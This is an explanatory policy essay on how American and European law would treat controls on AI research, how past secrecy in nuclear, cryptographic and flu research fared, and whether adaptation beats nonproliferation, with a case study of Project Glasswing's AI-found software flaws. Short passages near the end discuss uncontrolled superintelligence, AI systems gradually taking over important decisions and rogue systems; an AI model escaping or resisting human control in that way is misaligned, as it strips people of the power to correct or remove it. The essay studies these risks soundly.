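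*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American courts might treat controls on AI research. Scher also helped write MIRI's draft treaty, and the paper calls research classification a sound policy, so Mark and Scher are warning about legal obstacles they would prefer not to exist. However, they misreport part of their main precedent, a case about encryption.

### Are algorithms speech?

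Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that train and run a model, but not the model's weights. Programmers can read each other's training code, and people discuss the same techniques in papers and university courses. Nobody reads weights this way. A leading model may have trillions of them, and they determine what a machine calculates rather than expressing an idea to another person. Mark and Scher compare them to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes.

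The comparison comes from a dispute that began when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it along with its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed an export licence for the code, the paper and even instructions in English. It dropped the licence requirement for the paper only after he sued in 1995.

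Bernstein won three times before a trial judge. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for him, 2–1. The majority said cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code also controls a computer, but the majority replied that a text does not lose its protection by having a function. The dissenting judge considered encryption code mainly a tool, because most people who receive it want to run it rather than read it.

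The panel said in a footnote that it was expressing no opinion on object code, because Snuffle did not involve any. Mark and Scher write that the panel declined to protect object code, but it left that question undecided, so the status of weights is more open than they suggest. Their argument is still reasonable, but a developer could reply that scientists publish weights so that others can study a model and check its results.

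The panel's ruling is also no longer in force. In September 1999 the full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing could take place, and the appeals court then returned the case to the trial judge at Bernstein's request (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2000).

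At a hearing in October 2002, the government's lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of the new rules. According to a chronology on Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, the judge then dismissed the case for lack of ripeness, meaning that there was no concrete dispute to decide yet. His press release on the site, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), quotes her as saying that he could return if officials made a specific threat against him. She did not decide whether the new rules were constitutional. Bernstein had won four rulings against the old rules, but the case left no appeals-court precedent.

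A similar case did leave a precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed book chapter containing code, but told him that the same text in electronic form might need a licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states, held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that judges should consider what code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it, and sent the case back to the lower court for a decision on the revised export rules.

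Judges have since upheld restrictions on software that breaks copy protection, simulates nuclear reactions or helps people make untraceable guns. Mark and Scher find that these judges disagreed about whether software is speech but all accepted the government's reasons for regulating what the software did. Under this approach, a finished model probably gets the least protection because it is closest to a tool. A short written description of a better training method gets the most, although it is also the easiest to copy.

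### When may a government stop publication?

American courts apply different tests to different restrictions on speech.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the government needs |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on a particular publication | A court order against a magazine article | Proof of direct, immediate and irreparable harm |
| A licence that people must obtain before speaking | Official review of research papers | Clear standards, a short deadline and prompt review by a court |
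| A rule that depends on what the speech says | A ban on instructions for making a pathogen | A compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule |
| A rule aimed at something other than the message | Limits on what a program can do | An important interest and a rule closely related to it |

Mark and Scher expect classifying AI research to lead to the first kind of rule, which they call a classic prior restraint. The restraint comes when the government acts to stop publication, not when it marks a paper secret. In 1971, the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers. The test of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" comes from an opinion that only two justices joined, but later judges have relied on it.

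Suppose a researcher is about to publish a method that cuts training compute threefold. Before the method could hurt anyone, someone would have to read the paper, obtain chips, spend months training a model and misuse it. A court would find it hard to call that harm direct or immediate. A paper that showed how to make a widely available model give reliable instructions for building a pathogen would come much closer to meeting the test. Mark and Scher advise governments to classify only research with dangers of this kind. That narrow scheme would be easier to defend, but it would not cover most of the efficiency improvements that weaken compute limits.

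Only one American court has directly ruled on research that the law treats as secret from the moment of its creation. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Judge Robert Warren, sitting in the Western District of Wisconsin, blocked it in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. As an example of how such mistakes delay research, he described a French team in the late 1930s that failed to take full account of how neutrons multiply in a chain reaction, an error that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

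Warren also relied on what he called a "disparity of risk". A wrong ruling against the magazine would seriously damage freedom of the press, but people can repeal bad laws and correct a judge's errors. A wrong ruling against the government might contribute to a nuclear war.

Supporters of AI research controls could use both arguments, since a leaked algorithmic insight also saves rivals from failed experiments. But Congress had already passed a law covering bomb designs, nobody doubted what a hydrogen bomb could do, and Warren saw no reason why the public needed the technical details. AI training methods, by contrast, have many harmless uses, no equivalent statute covers them, and experts disagree about the danger. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for blocking publication because of a speculative risk, even a risk of human extinction.

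The order against the magazine did not keep the secret for long. In June, the defendants showed that two government reports describing the bomb's key concepts had been on open shelves at the Los Alamos library for several years. Warren kept the order in place in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), because officials had released the reports by mistake and no other publication explained all the concepts as fully. He could not tell whether foreign agents had read the reports. Other publications then printed the information and the government dropped the case, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. Morland's article appeared in November, and no higher court ruled on the order.

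### Existing secrecy laws

Warren based his decision on the Atomic Energy Act. The Act covers all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the special nuclear material that goes into them, and using that material to generate energy. This information is "born secret", meaning it is restricted from the moment someone creates it until officials declassify it. The rule applies to private and academic research as well as government work. Disclosing such data is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign country, or has reason to believe the disclosure will do so.

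Mark and Scher offer this law as a model for AI. Under an AI version, a student who found a much cheaper way to train models would immediately possess a state secret, perhaps without realising it. Congress would also find it harder to define dangerous AI research than atomic weapons. Mark and Scher acknowledge that secrecy would be harder to enforce too, because AI development requires fewer scarce materials. Even nuclear leaks seldom lead to prosecution under the Act, partly because a trial can reveal more secrets.

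The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which Scher cites as a precedent for reviewing research before publication, lets officials order inventors to keep a patent application secret if disclosure would harm national security. It applies even to inventions made without government money. But it would do little to control AI methods, because companies that protect methods as trade secrets and researchers who simply post papers online do not apply for patents.

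Export law restricts open research less than secret research. The Ninth Circuit noted in 1999 that most software needed no export licence if it was publicly available or came from teaching or fundamental research, but that encryption software did not qualify for these exemptions. Current rules still exempt published information and fundamental research, which means work that scientists ordinarily share and have not agreed to keep secret. University research usually qualifies, but a company's secret methods do not, so export controls apply mainly to knowledge that companies already withhold. To restrict published methods, officials would have to narrow the exemptions, which would revive the dispute over encryption.

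Congress would also have to act before any agency could classify AI research or license models. Recent Supreme Court decisions require clear authority from Congress for rules of major economic importance, and Mark and Scher conclude that no agency has it. President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law meant to secure supplies for national defence. That law might authorise a duty to report, but Mark and Scher doubt that it could authorise secrecy rules or limits on releasing models.

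Making rules is also slow. For a major rule, White House review can take 90 days, public comment 60 and final review another 90. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would halve in those 240 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from these steps. The exemption would help the rules keep up with the technology, but it would also remove one of researchers' main chances to object that a definition is too broad.

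### Reporting, reviewing and banning research

A duty to report compute, spending or efficiency figures does not stop anyone from speaking, so it is not a prior restraint, but there are also limits on what the government can make people say. The Supreme Court has allowed rules that require businesses to disclose plain facts in their advertising if the rules are reasonable and not too burdensome. In 2024, however, the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. A duty to report compute figures should therefore be easier to defend in court than a duty to publish an opinion on whether research endangers humanity.

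If the government forced companies to publish their methods, as it would under the AI 2040 plan for open research, it might owe the leading companies very large sums. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes.

Review before publication is harder to defend than a duty to report. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court said that a censor must decide quickly, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the censor must go to court and prove the case for suppression. The encryption rules failed this test. Agencies had 90 days to decide but could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline, and the applicant could not challenge a refusal in court.

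An AI law could avoid these faults. For example, it could give officials 14 days to examine a paper and then let the researcher publish unless the officials had persuaded a judge to intervene. But they would still need a strong enough reason to suppress the paper, and an ordinary advance in training efficiency would probably not be one. The government would have a stronger legal case against people who had agreed to review. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a contract that required a former CIA officer to submit his writing for approval. The government could demand similar promises from people who work on classified AI projects, but it has no such contract with most AI researchers. Companies can hold back their own papers, as DeepMind does, because the First Amendment restricts only the government.

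A ban on experiments might be easier to defend than a ban on publishing. Training a model is an activity, and governments already restrict dangerous experiments with pathogens and radioactive materials. If a ban targeted the danger of the resulting system and left people free to discuss the method, a court might apply a more lenient test. Under Junger v. Daley, the government would have to show that the harm was real and that the ban would reduce it. Challengers could reply that researchers abroad would make the same discovery within months.

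The ban's purpose would also matter. If officials prohibited an experiment to stop people from learning how to build better AI, judges might see the ban as an attempt to control knowledge. The panel in Bernstein's case warned that stopping the flow of scientific ideas would "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment". The Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment protects experiments.

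MIRI's draft treaty would combine these kinds of control by prohibiting countries from conducting, funding, teaching or publishing banned research. In the United States, the limits on conducting and funding research would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than those on teaching and publishing. Signing a treaty would not protect the limits from a constitutional challenge, because the Supreme Court has held that treaties cannot override constitutional rights.

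### Scientific freedom in Europe

European law protects research more explicitly but also leaves more room for limits. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights says scientific research shall be free of constraint. Governments may restrict that freedom by law if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and leaves the core of the right intact. Germany's constitution is stricter and allows limits only to protect other constitutional values, such as human life.

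The EU's AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except tests in real-world conditions. Companies must still meet the Act's duties on models they sell. But the Act gives officials little basis for controlling a new training method that researchers are still developing, so a research ban would need a new law.

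### Did earlier controls slow science?

The most successful precedent for research controls was voluntary. Before the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to withhold nuclear research that might help Germany build a bomb. A team in Paris refused in 1939 and published evidence that splitting a uranium atom releases extra neutrons, which make a chain reaction possible. But by 1940, physicists in the United States were withholding important papers.

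One of those papers showed that graphite absorbs few neutrons, so it works well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, but never got enough of it. A history that Mark and Scher quote suggests that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. Some historians think secrecy mattered less, because at least one German physicist realised that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and officials thought pure graphite would cost too much.

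When researchers stop publishing on a subject, they can also reveal that it is important. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they were probably building a bomb. Soviet spies later obtained the bomb's design. Secrecy helped during the war because few people could do the work, most of them feared the same enemy, and a bomb required enormous factories. Many more people can do AI research, and they work for competing companies and countries.

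Efforts to control cryptography did much less to keep the ideas secret. In 1977 a National Security Agency employee warned an engineering society that presenting papers at an upcoming conference might break arms-export rules. The researchers presented them anyway. The following year, officials placed a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application, then lifted it after protests. In the early 1980s some researchers agreed to send the agency their papers for voluntary review, but the main ideas were already public.

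British intelligence kept its own work secret more successfully, but could not stop others from repeating it. In the early 1970s, its mathematicians discovered the principles of public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely. They kept the discovery secret until 1997, but American academics had independently found and published the same ideas by 1977, so the secret was valuable for only a few years.

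Export controls delayed the use of strong encryption in commercial products, because American companies often sold weaker versions abroad. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make many websites fall back on the weak encryption designed to satisfy the old rules.

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each created a version of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which suggested that a similar virus might spread between people. That December, an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out important details. The scientists paused their experiments for a year from January 2012. In March the board reversed its advice after seeing revised papers, and both journals had published the work by June. Withholding the details was difficult partly because officials had no workable way to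 give them only to the scientists who needed them.

The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received it. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015.

The H5N1 review came after the experiments were over and other scientists had seen the results. The American government had more influence later, when it suspended funding for some similar experiments from 2014 to 2017. Suspending funding is a weaker tool for AI, because private companies pay for most frontier research.

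### How much freedom would researchers lose?

Surveillance would be the most immediate harm to civil liberties. Scher considers reviewing code, recording what researchers do on their work devices, requiring secure workplaces that ban personal devices, and running sting operations to catch people willing to join a secret project. Because AI systems can do research too, he also considers scanning the prompts and outputs of AI models on monitored chips. This scanning would have to cover virtually every relevant cluster to give inspectors high confidence, so it would also process millions of ordinary people's conversations.

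Scher's main reply is automated review, which would show inspectors only findings relevant to compliance. This would protect people from a curious inspector, but not from a government that secretly set the software to look for political dissent. False alarms would also remain a problem. In the earlier example of automated code review, about 98 per cent of the alerts concerned lawful work, and each false alarm might lead an official to examine an innocent researcher's files.

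Requiring a judge's approval is a useful safeguard for searches of particular people or buildings, because the judge can demand evidence first. Scher suggests an international judge appointed with the host country's consent. But this does not help people who are constantly monitored when nobody suspects them of anything. American law lets officials inspect some closely regulated businesses without a warrant, but in 2015 the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries, including gun sales and mining. AI companies might therefore be able to challenge routine inspections. In China, which would help lead the proposed treaty, courts answer to the Communist Party, so a domestic judge's approval would offer much less protection.

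Controls can also discourage lawful research. In Bernstein's case, the judges cited evidence that companies selling encryption had held back criticism of the export rules because they depended on the officials who enforced them. Junger said he had censored his own publications for fear of breaking the rules. People who cannot afford legal advice may lose the most.

Supporters usually reply that controls would be narrow. Scher and colleagues say their treaty would restrict only research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, but they expect that the restrictions may later expand. Scher suggests that researchers could register their plans in advance and get a quick automated decision, which would reduce uncertainty about what is legal. But a cautious official might refuse an unusual idea because nobody could tell where it would lead, and a scientist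 who expected refusal might never propose it.

Research controls would probably burden foreign scientists more than others. American export rules can treat a conversation with a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Junger worried that he might be unable to admit foreign students to his course, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. A more recent cautionary example is the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage. It ended in 2022 after critics said it had encouraged suspicion of researchers with ties to China.

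Rules could apply to topics instead of nationalities, and a treaty could impose the same limits on scientists in every member country. That would remove the most obvious discrimination. But if governments classified the research that remained legal, scientists would need security clearances to do it, and the United States normally gives those only to its own citizens. Many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on would lose access to their field.

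Controls could also protect large companies from competition. If a company had to spend $2 million a year on lawyers, secure systems and reports, that would be 0.02 per cent of a $10 billion research budget but 40 per cent of a $5 million one. Exempting small projects would help, and the draft treaty requires no approval for small training runs. But its research bans have no equivalent exemption, because a small team might make a dangerous discovery. A halt would partly answer the objection by stopping the leading companies' frontier research too, but they could still sell their existing models while newcomers could not train better ones to compete.

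Scher acknowledges that governments could also abuse the controls, and that even well-meaning officials could harm lawful work by applying the rules badly. A government might delay a critic's paper or refuse approval to a company it disliked. American companies could claim unequal treatment, but they would normally have to prove that the government had no rational reason for treating them differently, and an agency with technical expertise and secret evidence could easily supply such a reason.

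Scher and colleagues admit their treaty would create some routes to authoritarian rule, but think continuing to race towards superintelligence would create more. Advanced AI could help a small group monitor the public, spread propaganda and run a police state, and a superintelligence that nobody controlled could leave people with no power. If that outcome is likely and close, restricting research could protect more freedom than it takes away. However, they do not show how likely it is, and the controls would limit freedom from the start whether or not the danger was real.

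Their comparison resembles Warren's argument that people can repair damage to free speech but cannot undo a nuclear war. The argument is strongest for short, limited controls that courts and voters can still end. The proposed halt might last for decades, and the United States and China would each have a veto over changes to the list of banned research. If either government came to rely on the monitoring system for political control, its citizens might find the damage very hard to repair.

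## What can policy do if capabilities spread anyway?

If controls on compute and research can only delay the spread of a dangerous capability, governments can use the delay to prepare for it. They can help organisations fix vulnerable software, screen orders for dangerous materials and plan how to recover from an attack. Some researchers think such preparation should be the main response to the misuse of AI, and that governments should restrict access mainly to gain time.

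### Adaptation buffers

Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argues against trying to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely. Nuclear controls work partly because a bomb needs scarce material. If the amount of uranium needed kept falling, she writes, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The compute needed for a given AI capability does keep falling, so controls on that capability have to become steadily more invasive while working less well.

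Toner suggests that governments use the buffer for large defensive projects. To defend against hacking, they could train the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure, encourage companies to build defensive tools with the best models, and plan how to recover from a major attack. For engineered diseases, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, fund vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpile protective equipment, and expand disease monitoring. She is not an expert in either field and offers these only as examples.

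A government can lengthen the buffer by using better forecasts to start preparing earlier, or by using limited restrictions, such as a waiting period before developers publish a model's weights, to delay the capability's spread. Suppose a defence takes 18 months to build, officials foresee the capability and start work four months before it appears, and open-weight models match it seven months afterwards. Society is then exposed for 18 − (4 + 7) = 7 months, until the defence is ready.

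Those numbers are invented, but governments often do need longer than the buffer lasts. Review and public comment alone can take 240 days, or about eight months, for a major American rule, while open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by only six to seven months. Toner accepts that adaptation may fail if AI advances very quickly or several new dangers arrive at once. Someone might also find a technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

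### Choosing what to prepare

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for finding suitable defences that divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, other people gain access to it, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Compute and research controls act on the first two stages. Adaptation takes the spread as given and acts on the other three.

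| Kind of measure | Against AI-written emails that trick staff into giving up secrets | Against terrorist hacking of infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance: make the dangerous use harder or costlier | Hide staff contact details | Agree with other countries to track and prosecute attackers |
| Defence: stop the use from causing harm | Train staff and limit who can open sensitive files | Use AI to find and fix security flaws |
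| Remedy: limit the damage afterwards | Keep some false documents among the real ones | Give hospitals backup power and practise restarting the grid |

Bernardi and colleagues propose that governments repeatedly assess the risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure whether they worked. They also want companies to release models in stages, and governments to encourage defensive uses of frontier models while those models are still better than anything attackers can obtain. Monitoring AI research would help governments assess the risks, because reports on large training runs can show where new capabilities are likely to appear.

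Adaptation can be slow even when the danger is clear. Bernardi and colleagues point out that it took decades to introduce measures against smoking after its effects were widely understood. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to make society more resilient to AI "uneven and largely untested".

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose restrictions more strongly than Toner does. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they reject nonproliferation, by which they mean any policy that limits how many people can obtain powerful AI. Their examples include export controls, licences for building models and bans on open weights.

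They want governments to build resilience, which means acting before a harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. Their measures include early warning systems, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and incentives for software developers to use AI defensively. They expect all of these to help however AI develops. They also favour open model releases and more competition, but concede that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

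Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation can make society more fragile. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. If only a few companies could offer powerful AI, a flaw in one model could similarly affect every product built on it. A government that relied on powerful AI staying scarce would also be badly prepared if someone leaked a model's weights.

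*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, accepts that testing models before release could give defenders useful time, but argues that restrictions can gain a few months at most. It proposes using that time to bring AI-assisted security testing to schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and to pay experts who find flaws in systems beyond technology companies' products.

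Narayanan and Kapoor's precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale that people cannot match. Attackers could use them too, but fuzzers became mainly a defensive tool. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the change to AI to be painless, and recall that in the internet's early years 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites.

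They also say governments have done so little because resilience requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can order a few AI companies to do something almost immediately. This is a problem for their own proposal, which needs thousands of institutions to act and may not be ready in the few months available.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is a real test of giving defenders a head start in cyber security. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Through the project, it gave selected organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to the model so that they could secure their software first.

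By 22 May, about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. But the volunteers who maintain much open-source software could not keep up. They had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to slow down.

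On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, and that it had yet to develop safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). By then, selected defenders had had exclusive access to this class of model for nine weeks.

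Toner's buffer lasted longer because Fable's safeguards still limited attackers' access to its full abilities. The buffer arguably ended on 4 November, 30 weeks after Glasswing began, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. That model did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated networks. Two days before the release, Anthropic (2026) had updated its public count of the flaws its models had found in open-source software.

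| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 without outside review | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, puts the number of fixes at only 217 and calls the result a staggering failure. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traced the lower number to a status label in Anthropic's public ledger, which leaves out many flaws that maintainers have fixed. VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's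 scanning service.

The 12 per cent figure leaves out fixes that partners such as Microsoft made to their own products, because outsiders cannot count those fixes. Some of the reports were recent, and a few may describe flaws that do not exist. But a fix protects only the people who install it, and publishing one can help attackers for a while. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had updated.

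Large software projects coped better than small ones. Epoch AI found that 21 major organisations published more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws in June as in their previous record month, although growing interest in finding flaws may explain part of the rise. The Linux kernel project fixed more than 1,000 flaws in October (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

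Smaller projects need someone else to check AI findings first. In a pilot for six open-source projects, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

### What attackers did in the meantime

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new.

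The rise began about two months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights, so attackers did not have to wait for a downloadable model as good as Mythos. Glasswing's partners searched important software for unknown flaws, while these attackers targeted organisations that had neglected basic security. A hospital that does not install updates gains little when Microsoft fixes more flaws. The delay therefore seems to have helped large software companies much more than the schools, hospitals and small businesses that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about.

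None of this shows whether restricting Mythos prevented attacks, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released it to everyone in April. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. The number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws in time. In early November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws companies were finding, but Moonshot had not yet published Kimi's weights.

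A head start may also help defenders less than it seems. According to the NCSC's summary of *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. For example, an attacker loses little if an AI agent makes a mistake, but a hospital cannot let an agent experiment on the systems that keep patients alive.

### Harms that allow no second chance

Adaptation is easier against cyberattacks than against engineered pandemics. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, and a victim with good backups can usually recover. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people before anyone had made a vaccine, so a defence that works against most attacks may not be good enough.

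Suppose 100 groups each try once to release an engineered pathogen, and defences stop each attempt with 99 per cent probability. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. If restrictions on AI left only ten groups able to try, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. This is the best argument for restricting a capability even when defences are good, although the benefit lasts only while the restriction keeps the capability from the other 90 groups.

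Safeguards run by AI companies do not solve the problem of misuse once people can download capable models. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* makes this point about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons: if someone runs a model on their own hardware, nobody else can detect the misuse or make the model refuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that information is only part of what a biological attack requires. The attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and laboratory skill, and governments can control the materials and equipment without restricting AI. Screening DNA orders would also help against attackers who do not use AI. This is a good reason to start screening immediately, but the argument is less reassuring over the long term, because better AI guidance could make up for some of the skill an attacker lacks.

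Uncontrolled AI is even harder to prepare for than misuse. Toner limits her argument to misuse because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues also apply their method to AI systems that gradually take over important decisions. They suggest limiting automation and requiring human approval for the most serious decisions. Their remedy is to remove harmful systems from power, which works only if people still have enough control to do so.

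Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe of this kind speculative. They expect organisations to test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, and think that secure infrastructure would protect against rogue systems as well as human attackers. They advise governments to promote open models cautiously and to be ready to change course. But governments cannot recall open weights, so if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong, it may be too late to change course.

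### The risks of restriction

Restrictions carry dangers even when they aim to prevent catastrophic harm. Removing knowledge of viruses from a model could make it less useful to terrorists, but also to scientists who develop treatments. If only a few companies are allowed to build advanced AI, only their staff will have the access needed for some kinds of safety research. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect controls to expand as training gets cheaper. They ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance whether they would accept bans on open weights, government approval of every new model or limits on where researchers may travel.

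These objections apply most strongly to indefinite restrictions. A delay of a few months, like the one Anthropic imposed on itself, has much smaller drawbacks, and Toner supports such delays.

Governments could still be justified in restricting a capability for longer if it might cause a pandemic, but they would also need other defences. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a single breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could defeat a policy based on scarcity. If a government had kept the capability scarce for ten years without improving DNA screening or vaccine production, the population would be no better protected when that breakthrough came.
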